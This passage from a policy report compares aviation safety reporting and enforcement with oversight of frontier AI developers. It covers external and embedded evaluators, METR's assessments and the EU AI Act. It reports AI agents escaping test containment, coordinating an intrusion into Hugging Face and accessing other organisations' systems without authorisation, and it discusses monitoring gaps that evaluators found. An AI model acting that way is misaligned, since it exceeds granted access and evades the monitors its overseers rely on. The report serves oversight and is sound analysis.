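| Who receives the report | NASA | Company, employees' representative and FAA | FAA |
| What the reporter gains | No fine or suspension, though the FAA can still find a violation | No FAA action, and retraining if necessary | No FAA action |
| What gets no protection | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, incompetence | Deliberate or reckless acts, crimes, drugs, alcohol, falsification | Deliberate or reckless violations, doubts about the company's fitness, most violations the FAA already knew about |
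| Deadline | 10 days | Flexible | 24 hours after detection |

All three schemes exclude deliberate violations, as opposed to slips such as a pilot mishearing an altitude. This exclusion would matter a great deal in AI, because most of what an AI evaluator wants to hear about may be deliberate violations. In the invented case, the team knowingly postponed a promised test. If it then released the model untested, none of these schemes would protect that decision. An AI scheme could protect the engineer who reports such a decision without protecting the company that made it.

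### Whether reporting made flying safer

NASA credits ASRS with contributing to several major improvements, including crew training that encourages junior pilots to speak up and a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. It also gives smaller examples, such as Los Angeles airport's promise to enlarge and move a painted X after an alert about confusing taxiway markings. These benefits are plausible, but NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Engines, navigation and training improved over the same 50 years, and nobody can observe how American aviation would have fared without the reporting system.

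The number of reports, like the injury logs of American workplaces, is a poor measure of safety. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs staff reporting programmes for smaller operators, received fewer reports in 2025. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports about 1,458 events and describes the decline as an encouraging sign that safety measures are working. Earlier that year, the foundation had warned that employees might be taking part less, and AIN thought this explanation more likely because other reporting systems were still busy.

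Safety reports achieve little when nobody acts on them, as a collision in January 2025 showed. An Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots had filed 85 ASAP reports about close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. The chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, told Congress that the FAA's air traffic organisation had access to many sources of safety data and still missed the danger (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

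Radar data was more complete than the pilots' reports. Helicopters on two nearby routes came within 500 feet of an arriving or departing aeroplane an average of 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. The two counts cover slightly different events, but voluntary reports evidently captured only part of the problem. The FAA hadn't used the radar data to track such encounters before the crash. Another of its systems automatically flagged 874 possible safety events around the airport in three years. FAA reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule, and classed none of the events as a near collision.

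The FAA's own staff also had reasons not to report problems. At the NTSB's hearing, an investigator said that staff feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. Legal protection for people who report problems is not much use if their managers discourage them from reporting.

Reporting has given aviation a great deal of information, and some of it led to specific repairs. There is much less evidence that it reduced accidents overall. For AI, the Washington collision suggests collecting automatic records, such as logs of every time an agent tries to get round its restrictions, alongside staff reports. It also suggests giving a named official the job of looking for patterns in them, including patterns that don't involve a broken rule.

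### Separate organisations for evidence, accidents and penalties

In American aviation, three agencies divide the work that an AI oversight body might try to do alone. NASA collects reports of events that could have led to accidents, the NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes, and the FAA makes the rules and imposes penalties. Pilots can be frank with NASA because it does not penalize them. The NTSB can blame the FAA, as it did after the Washington collision, but an agency investigating its own oversight would find it harder to assign blame.

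AI regulation could have a similar division. An independent evaluator would test models and take confidential reports from developers' staff, while a separate enforcer would inspect and punish using evidence it gathered itself. The engineer in the invented case could tell the evaluator about the missing test without giving the enforcer evidence against him. The enforcer could still discover the missing test by inspecting the test records.

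NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because thousands of pilots report every month. An AI developer would be harder to hide because there are only about half a dozen. An AI scheme could still conceal which of a company's many engineers had reported, and this may matter more, since an engineer has more to fear from his manager than from the regulator. NASA also doesn't verify the reports, whereas an AI evaluator would have to run tests and would learn which model it was testing. The evaluator would need to agree beforehand which findings it must pass on.

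One objection to separation is that an evaluator without power is easy to ignore. NASA can't make anyone act on its alerts, and the NTSB can't make the FAA adopt its recommendations. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require certain passenger flights to carry equipment that shows pilots nearby traffic. In November 2024 the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate. The Washington collision happened two months later. In an NTSB simulation, such equipment would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact and told them where to look. The system they had warned them about 20 seconds before impact and said only "Traffic, traffic". The recommendation the FAA rejected wouldn't have covered that airline flight, but it was for the same technology.

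After the collision, which killed 67 people, the FAA responded much faster to the NTSB, even though the NTSB still had no power to compel it to act. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urgently recommended closing part of a helicopter route when aircraft were using a particular runway. Three days later, the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts altogether.

There are ways to address that weakness without giving the evaluator the power to punish. By law, the Department of Transportation must answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days, and the NTSB publishes its opinion of the response. This makes refusals visible but evidently doesn't prevent them. For a dangerous AI model, 90 days would usually be too long. A legislature could make certain findings by the evaluator automatically delay a release for, say, two weeks while the enforcer decides what to do. The evaluator would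 then be hard to ignore, even without the power to fine anyone. Developers' staff might become more guarded about those findings, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

### Southwest Airlines and the uninspected aircraft

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage in flight, and one person died. The FAA later required airlines to inspect older 737s regularly for cracks. On 14 March 2007 Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed these inspections on 46 aircraft and told its FAA maintenance inspector the next day.

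The inspector should have made sure that Southwest grounded the aircraft. Instead, he encouraged the airline to use the voluntary disclosure programme, which would spare it a penalty. The FAA accepted the disclosure on 19 March, when Southwest stated that it was complying again. But the aircraft made 1,451 flights in the eight days after the airline first told the FAA, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. When Southwest inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five. These figures come from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008).

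Southwest told the FAA about the problem within a day, as the programme intended, but the FAA's oversight then failed. One inspector could both accept and close the disclosure, and his office's manager didn't realise how serious it was. Southwest's contact for the FAA had recently worked for that inspector and had joined the airline within two weeks of leaving the agency. The FAA had also accepted several earlier disclosures of missed safety directives without making sure that Southwest had fixed the cause. The airline violated four different directives eight times between December 2006 and the middle of 2008.

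The FAA also had little independent information. It hadn't reviewed Southwest's system for complying with safety directives since 1999, and when Southwest made its disclosure, FAA inspectors hadn't completed 21 important inspections for at least five years. One FAA inspector had raised concerns as early as 2003. After he pressed those concerns, the agency took him off oversight work for five months because of an anonymous complaint that was never substantiated. The inspector who had let the aircraft fly was transferred to another office.

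The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General also blamed a 2003 customer service policy in which the FAA defined its customers as the companies it certified and served, not the passengers. This resembles the cultural capture that worried critics of bank examiners, except that the FAA had written it into policy.

The FAA proposed a fine of more than $10 million, and Southwest later settled for $7.5 million. The agency accepted most of the inspector general's recommendations, but it refused to rotate supervising inspectors and only partly accepted a proposal for an independent office to investigate its employees' safety concerns. A later rule barred airlines from using former inspectors as their representatives to the FAA for two years after they left the agency. A 2012 law requires the FAA to check whether a newly disclosed violation has the same cause as an earlier one.

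These changes closed the gaps in the disclosure programme but didn't permanently repair the FAA's relationship with Southwest. AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* describes later findings that the airline had failed to properly certify 88 used 737s it bought overseas. Inspectors found dealing with the airline intimidating, and senior FAA leaders interfered with the local oversight office between 2018 and 2020. Requiring a second official to sign a disclosure form does little if both officials are under the same pressure.

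### How Boeing employees certified the 737 MAX

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA must certify that the design is safe. The agency has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it has long authorised people in the industry to do some of the checking. Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a unit of Boeing employees approve designs and test results for the FAA. Boeing chooses, pays and manages these employees. When the 737 MAX was in development, the unit had about 1,500 members and the FAA office overseeing it had roughly 45 staff.

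The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly. This contributed to a Lion Air crash in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

In 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, a delay he considered catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

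The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing by November 2016. During development, Boeing made the aircraft's MCAS flight-control software considerably more powerful and allowed it to operate at low speeds. FAA engineers didn't fully understand the system until after the first crash, partly because Boeing had presented it as a minor change to an existing feature. The FAA relied on Boeing's information to decide how much of the checking to delegate, so it couldn't make that decision sensibly.

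The FAA has a separate voluntary disclosure programme for aircraft makers and companies with delegated powers, described in its *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016), but this didn't fill the gap. In 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed didn't work on most MAX aircraft, and it didn't tell the FAA until after the Lion Air crash.

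The FAA also hesitated after it learned more about the risk. In December 2018, about three months before the second crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency had reminded pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

An AI regulator short of experts might similarly ask a developer's safety team to run the required tests and certify the results. The Gujarat auditors at least worked for separate firms, whereas the developer would control this team's pay, promotions and share options. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the members of Boeing's unit and banned managers from interfering with them. It also restricted the FAA from delegating certification of new safety-critical features until the agency has reviewed the company's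 assumptions about them. An AI regulator that followed this last rule could delegate very little at first, because so much of what matters in a frontier model is new.

### The prosecution of Boeing

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group that decided how much training MAX pilots needed. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the department promised to drop the charge after three years if Boeing reformed. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, but only $243.6 million of this was a criminal fine. The rest was compensation, with $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for victims' families. The agreement didn't require an independent monitor. A jury later acquitted the only employee prosecutors had charged.

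On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department was due to end, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers hadn't refitted the bolts that held it. The department concluded in May that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal in December. In 2025 the department made a new agreement that required about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending but no guilty plea. The judge dismissed the case that November, although he doubted that this served the public interest, and victims' relatives asked an appeals court to intervene.

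The FAA's own measures probably had more effect on Boeing's day-to-day conduct. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and after the panel blew out, it limited MAX production to 38 a month. Boeing could pay a fine and carry on as before, but under the limit it lost the income from any aircraft it wasn't allowed to build.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, about 25 minutes of the company's 2024 revenue. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to sign off an aircraft that the member thought didn't meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The alleged violations occurred between September 2023 and February 2024, about three years after Congress had banned such interference. Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some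 of the final certificates. It had already renewed the company's delegated powers for three years, so Boeing employees were still certifying aircraft on the government's behalf in 2026.

### When leniency becomes tolerance

Regulators can decide separately whether to punish a company and whether to let it keep operating. The FAA could have waived Southwest's fine and still grounded the 46 aircraft that afternoon. The airline would still have had a reason to report, and no passenger would have flown on an uninspected plane. Instead, the inspector neither sought a penalty nor enforced the inspections. An AI oversight body could likewise waive the penalty for a missing test and still hold back the model.

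Leniency also worked better where the person reporting couldn't choose who would judge the report. NASA has no stake in whether the FAA punishes a pilot, and the ASAP committee includes people with different loyalties. At Southwest, by contrast, one inspector handled a disclosure from his former subordinate. As in banking, a second opinion from officials with different loyalties would be a useful safeguard.

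The first report of an honest mistake gives the regulator new information, but a fifth report of the same mistake mostly shows that the first four fixes didn't work. By then, the regulator would lose little information if a penalty discouraged further reports. AI developers release models often enough for such a pattern to appear within a year or two. A regulator could forgive the first late test, require a binding plan after the second and fine the developer after the third. For this to work, it would have to count tests that were late for the same reason as repeats, even if they concerned different dangers.

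The regulator also has to be able to discover problems that nobody reports. Pilots know that a controller may have seen their mistake, which gives them a reason to send the NASA form. Boeing knew far more about MCAS than the FAA did and had little reason to expect the agency to find out for itself, so an offer of leniency gave it little incentive to disclose what it knew.

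## AI oversight that rests on the developer's consent

The FAA can ground an aircraft without its maker's consent. UK AISI and CAISI have no such power over an AI model, and neither do the private evaluators who have recently begun working inside AI companies. All of them see only what a developer agrees to show them, for as long as it agrees. They have still found faults and published some unwelcome conclusions, but it is hard to tell how much they miss because the developer usually decides where they may look.

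### How UK AISI and CAISI get access

Both institutes negotiate with each developer separately. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements covered testing major new models before and after release, and joint research on how to evaluate them. Britain's 2025 memoranda with the same two companies are voluntary and not legally binding.

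An institute can complain if a developer refuses access, but it has no power to require it. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers backed the idea of government testing before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI anything close to that. The other developers faced no penalty. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI did let both the UK and US institutes test new models before release, so waiting for voluntary cooperation had some success.

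Handing over a model late can do almost as much damage as refusing to hand it over, and outsiders are less likely to notice. An institute that gets a model four days before launch may have time to run automated tests, but not for a specialist to spend two weeks trying to get round the safeguards.

Dependence on developers can also affect what an institute publishes. When UK AISI released its first test results in May 2024, it referred to the five models by colour instead of naming them. Readers learned that every model's safeguards were easy to get round, but not which companies had built the models. Later reports named the models.

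Most outside tests also leave out what happens inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. Such a test can show that a model is good at hacking, but not whether the developer's own staff already use the model on sensitive systems or whether anyone monitors it there.

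### Whether dependence on goodwill silences evaluators

Evaluators who need a developer's goodwill can still publish its faults. UK AISI relies on Anthropic and OpenAI for access, but in August 2026 it reported on unsanctioned actions by both companies' models, and in September it published a critical report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Even an institute that publishes its criticism could choose milder words or leave out its most embarrassing example to keep a developer's goodwill. This is hard to rule out because readers have no franker version of the report to compare it with. The way evaluators treat developers whose permission they don't need may offer a clue. In 2025, CAISI harshly criticised the Chinese company DeepSeek after testing models whose weights were public. But American officials also had political reasons to be tough on a Chinese company, so this is weak evidence that evaluators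 go easier on developers whose consent they need.

UK AISI is also in a stronger position than most evaluators, because a developer that shut it out would annoy a government that could pass a law in response. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, has no such backing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily shared models and information. METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The finding was unflattering to the companies, but they had agreed that METR could publish without their approval. The public version did leave out some of the supporting context, and it didn't mark each omission.

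### How far developers kept their earlier pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) rated 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about the promises companies made at the White House in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

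A company that protects its model weights well but never describes how would also score zero, so the study measures public evidence more than conduct. Good security may require keeping some details secret. But without access, an oversight body can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing has good security or none.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Twenty companies eventually made the promise. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, report that 12 companies had published one by May 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated those 12 frameworks against risk management practice in other dangerous industries and gave them scores between 8% and 35%. Most of the companies therefore published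 a framework within a few months of the deadline, which is easy to check, but the frameworks were weak by that standard.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 shows how a developer can dispute whether it has broken a promise. Google made the model widely available about three weeks before publishing its safety documentation, and treated the first release as experimental. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. If the commitments had been set out in a statute, a court could have decided whether they covered an "experimental" release.

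In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped a commitment in its safety framework to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The company argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument and could be right, but it also means that the promise held only while keeping it required little sacrifice. A pause was always going to require the most sacrifice when rivals were close behind, which is when outsiders would most have wanted to rely on the promise.

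### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were in contact with one another, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

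Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. In August, NPR reported that a Meta model had compromised another company's systems, also during a test. The incidents led to a response from the European Commission and investigations in the United States.

All of these events happened during the developers' own testing. An evaluator who tested the finished models through an external interface would have had little chance of spotting the weak containment. Charnock and colleagues use the incidents to argue for embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. METR had already tried an embedded assessment that spring.

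### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, METR employee David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor and restrict the company's AI agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions. METR (2026) reported that he found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had since fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in the company's published risk report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model.

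One fault made the monitoring system mislabel some of the agents' activity, so the system was much less likely to check that activity. METR called the fault "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A remote evaluator would probably have missed it. Anthropic fixed another monitoring gap within 24 hours of hearing about it.

Anthropic responded quickly for a company under no legal pressure, but it wanted its monitoring to work, and the repair apparently didn't delay a product. Three weeks of testing can't show how Anthropic would have reacted if the remedy had been to postpone a valuable release.

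The exercise was also small, since Rein examined only a subset of the monitoring and security systems. METR and Anthropic made only tentative plans for a follow-up, and METR's public account describes no procedure for escalating a complaint if Anthropic had refused to fix a problem.

### METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate how its agents had behaved. They first planned to stay for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they questioned how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps. METR and Redwood Research published these details in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

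The extra visits gave the evaluators much more evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which are records of what each agent did and how it reasoned, that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some overlapping with the first set, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the shared message board. The evaluators traced a random sample of messages back to their authors and estimated that they now had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. If the investigation had ended on its original date, it would have relied on a much smaller set that the company had selected.

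Even so, there was a lot they couldn't examine:

- They couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- They had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset.
- The agreement excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.
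- It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

The agreed scope covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. A bank examiner would have been at least as interested in why the company took so long to notice.

Many of the transcripts also ran to millions of words or word fragments, too much for three people to read. The evaluators gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that the evaluators sometimes took a while to catch. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The evaluators noticed no deliberate deception in the model's analysis but said they weren't confident they would have detected it.

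METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. It depended on OpenAI for access. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a description of the scope and terms, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The two sides agreed on wording to describe the gaps, and METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

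METR also admitted in a footnote that knowing a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident affected its judgment calls while drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. It stands by its main claims. This is better evidence about the effect of goodwill than anything in UK AISI's reports, because it comes from the people who made the choices. It suggests that dependence can affect emphasis and wording even when evaluators are candid enough to publish damaging facts, though outsiders cannot tell how large the effect was.

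### Seven choices in designing an assessment

Charnock and colleagues focus on the risks from a developer's own use of AI. They set out seven decisions that a developer and its evaluators need to make before they begin.

| Decision | Main options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what those agents can do; whether models behave as intended throughout training and use | At least all three |
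| Where to get information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees doing similar work |
| How long to stay | Fixed period, flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When to investigate | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand |
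| What to publish | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Where to take serious findings | Nowhere in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, a government body | The safety employee, then the board, and eventually government |

The recommendation that evaluators stay continuously is based on how quickly AI companies change. A developer may give its agents new tools or permissions a week after the evaluators leave, which makes their findings out of date. Evaluators who stay can also check that a repair still works. The main drawbacks are the demand on evaluators' time, which is scarce, and the risk that they become too close to the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators where there are enough of them, or having colleagues who don't work at the company review the findings.

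Unannounced visits would make it harder for a developer to tidy its records beforehand. But inspectors at an AI company still need vetting, a managed laptop and someone to grant them access, so the developer learns of the visit in advance. A permanent on-site team partly solves this problem because it is already there when someone postpones a test.

Having evaluators work in a developer's offices can avoid some of the security risks of remote testing. A developer might still expect visitors to be the greater risk, because they may overhear commercial secrets and could later join a competitor. But remote testing means sending credentials or sensitive data over the internet to an organisation that attackers may find easier to penetrate. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive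 information. On the premises, a developer can log what evaluators open and stop them from taking copies.

The publication terms matter most for the public. An exit clause would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. Charnock and colleagues think this might persuade more companies to take part, but it could reduce a damning report to a notice that a review took place. They prefer giving developers a narrow right to remove sensitive information, while evaluators keep editorial control and state whether each removal matters to their conclusions. The developer would then publish its reply, including its reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

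### Where an evaluator can take a serious finding

In the hypothetical case of the skipped test, the evaluator has five days and no power to delay the release. Without an agreed procedure, she can raise the problem only with the team that skipped the test.

Under the first formal option, she reports to a named senior employee who is responsible for safety and accountable for the company's response. This is quick and should at least bring the problem to someone outside the team that caused it. But the employee may have less influence than whoever wants to launch on time, or may prefer to downplay the problem.

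The next option is the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Such a body might have the authority to stop the release, but it would have to be independent enough to use that authority. The agreement would have to specify which findings are serious enough to refer to the body. A board that meets every few months would also need an emergency procedure.

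As a last resort, the evaluator could send a largely unredacted report to a government body. Charnock and colleagues would limit this to exceptional cases, such as an imminent danger or a possible violation of the law, and they accept that developers may refuse this condition as long as assessments are voluntary. The choice of recipient would matter because UK AISI could understand the report but couldn't order the developer to do anything, whereas the AI Office might be able to act if the facts met its legal conditions.

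Charnock and colleagues also want agreements to protect evaluators who go directly to the authorities when the agreed reporting route fails. This resembles tripartism, except that the watchdog works on the developer's premises at the developer's invitation. Few companies will want to sign such a clause. Without one, a confidentiality agreement could make an evaluator afraid to report a danger they know about.

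### What happened to the pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to host outside evaluators on a continuing basis and give them desks, company laptops and much the same permissions as its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not commit to doing the same.

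On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Under that wording, a developer could plausibly claim to comply by hiring one firm for a narrow test and keeping the results private. Without official monitoring, the companies may be left to judge their own compliance.

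Anthropic began carrying out its promise within about a month. In October it gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may describe the removals publicly and say whether they were justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

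METR was the only organisation with this much access. Anthropic also has a middle tier of evaluators, who see less but can publish without its permission, and a lower tier, who do narrow reviews and need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lower tier. The phrase "independent evaluators reviewed this model" in a press release could therefore refer to very different arrangements.

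METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, tested how much the new openness benefited the public. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

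For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a much wider right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic and METR may have agreed on the terms before the new arrangement began. Anthropic's reason also makes sense for safety, since publishing methods for faster AI research could intensify the AI race. But readers have to trust METR's judgment on the central evidence. METR did list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is more than bank examiners usually tell the public.

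One employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had therefore also begun to give outsiders deep access, but the exercise was temporary, much like Anthropic's in March. Altman's promise is easier to keep than Amodei's because it was vaguer about how long evaluators would stay.

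The team is also very small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will struggle just to keep up with its documents. Krell's firm sells security services, but the comparison with banking supports him, since the Federal Reserve's larger teams of examiners still missed problems.

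### Checking a developer against its own framework

An embedded evaluator can look for dangers that nobody has written down, while a third-party compliance review only checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. A developer with a weak framework could easily pass a compliance review.

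The designs they describe range from very light to thorough. In the lightest, an accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts and published policies. The developer announces that a review took place but doesn't delay anything because of the result. In the invented case, this reviewer would find a policy requiring the hacking test but would probably never learn that the team had skipped it.

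In the most thorough design, accountants and technical experts turn the framework into a detailed list of controls. Every 12 months they check the list against internal records, interviews and the systems themselves. The developer publishes a summary, gives the detailed results to important outsiders, and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. These reviewers would have a good chance of finding the missing test. But if the model was released in October and they arrived in March, it would already have been on sale for five months.

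Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance partly because employees work more carefully when they expect an audit. Staff may also tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior managers, as managers did with inspectors in the mines and nursing homes that Braithwaite studied. The evidence comes from other industries. Staff can also become more guarded. Reviews also create some security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

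Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to compliance reviews by May 2025. A board might want one even if no regulator asked for it, because directors can't easily tell whether the company follows its framework. This use doesn't depend on politics, and it gives the company some reason to choose a reviewer who will tell the board the truth, although the managers who hire the reviewer may prefer a favorable report.

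### The case for relying on consent

Voluntary arrangements can start quickly. OpenAI and the outside investigators reached an agreement on 29 July, less than three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and published their report four weeks later. The Illinois law won't require audits until 2028. When companies change their systems every few weeks, an imperfect inspection now may prevent more harm than a better one in two years.

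Consent also seems to encourage candour. The investigators at OpenAI spoke in some depth with nine researchers and described them as forthcoming. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. If METR could fine Anthropic, the company's lawyers would probably want to attend some of those conversations. NASA offers pilots the same bargain, but a pilot can report without her employer's permission.

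Many governments don't yet have a better alternative to voluntary oversight. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information and found most of them weaker on safety evaluation, verification and compliance than on setting up institutions. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Voluntary assessments can also help future regulators learn what to ask for. Before METR's work at Anthropic, a legislator drafting a right of access wouldn't have known which monitoring systems to include or how long an inspection takes.

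### The case against relying on consent

The developers that decline voluntary oversight may be the ones that most need inspection. Researchers suspected the same of the Gujarat factories that filed no audit reports. A frontier developer can decline even more easily than those factories could, since no law requires it to take part. Charnock and colleagues worry that voluntary assessments expose well-intentioned companies to bad publicity and lawsuits while protecting those that refuse.

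A developer can also cooperate on every question except the most important one. OpenAI answered seven questions about its agents in detail but kept its safeguards out of scope. Anthropic let METR see its evidence on faster AI research but kept most of it from the public. Both developers had defensible reasons, but neither evaluator could appeal the decision.

Oversight that rests on the developer's consent would be weakest in a real dispute. Suppose METR told Anthropic that a new model was too dangerous to release, and the company disagreed while a rival was about to launch. Anthropic could release the model anyway, and METR could publish its objection. Publishing might be enough if customers or employees cared, but buyers who wanted the best model could easily ignore the objection. Anthropic could also let METR's access lapse when it suited the company and describe this as a change of contractor.

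Some of these problems have remedies short of full regulation. A large customer, such as a government department, could buy models only from developers that host evaluators with the right to publish, so developers that refused would lose sales. Independent funding also helps evaluators. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need fees from developers, but it still needs their permission to enter. Only a law can give evaluators the right to stay after a developer has asked them to leave.

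## How the European Union enforces its rules on AI developers

The European Commission can enforce the AI Act without developers' consent, but in the four months after its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, it mostly requested information. It sent formal requests to more than 30 companies, then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents that summer. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies. Four months is too short to show whether the Commission's approach works.

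### The steps in the AI Act

Article 53 of the Act requires anyone who provides a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers.

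| Step | What the Commission can do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Discuss tests, safeguards and possible remedies | None; optional before each of the next three steps |
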